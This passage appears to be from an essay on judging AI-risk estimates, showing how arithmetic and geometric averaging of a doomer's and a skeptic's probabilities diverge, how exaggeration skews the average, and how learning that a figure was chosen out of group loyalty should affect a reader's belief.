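A reader who distrusts both camps may want to average their probabilities, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 90% and 0.01% is 45%. The geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of their product, gives about 3%. There is no special reason to treat either method as neutral, and the two answers could support opposite policies.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because people can move the reader's estimate without having learned anything about AI. If the doomer moves from 90% to 99% just to impress her friends, the second method gives 9%, three times as much as before. If the skeptic then drops from 0.01% to 0.0001%, also without new evidence, it gives about 1%.

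Averaging probabilities works well when people make independent errors that tend to cancel out. Members of the same camp share many of their errors, and the two camps may not be wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The true risk could be close to one camp's number, or outside the range of both. Comparing the camps' reasons would be better than averaging their numbers.

#### What group pressure can't show

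Suppose a reader learns that a doomer would have said 50% whatever the evidence was. The doomer was then just as likely to say it without strong reasons as with them, so the ratio is 1, and the reader should keep her original 10% probability that the doomer has strong reasons. If she had already raised that probability because of the statement, she should return it to 10%, not lower.

Proof that an accelerationist said 0% to keep her friends would remove one reason to feel safe, but it wouldn't be a reason to feel afraid. Discovering that every member of both camps had chosen a number purely out of loyalty wouldn't change how dangerous AI is. Readers would then have to judge the danger from how AI systems behave and how well people can control them.
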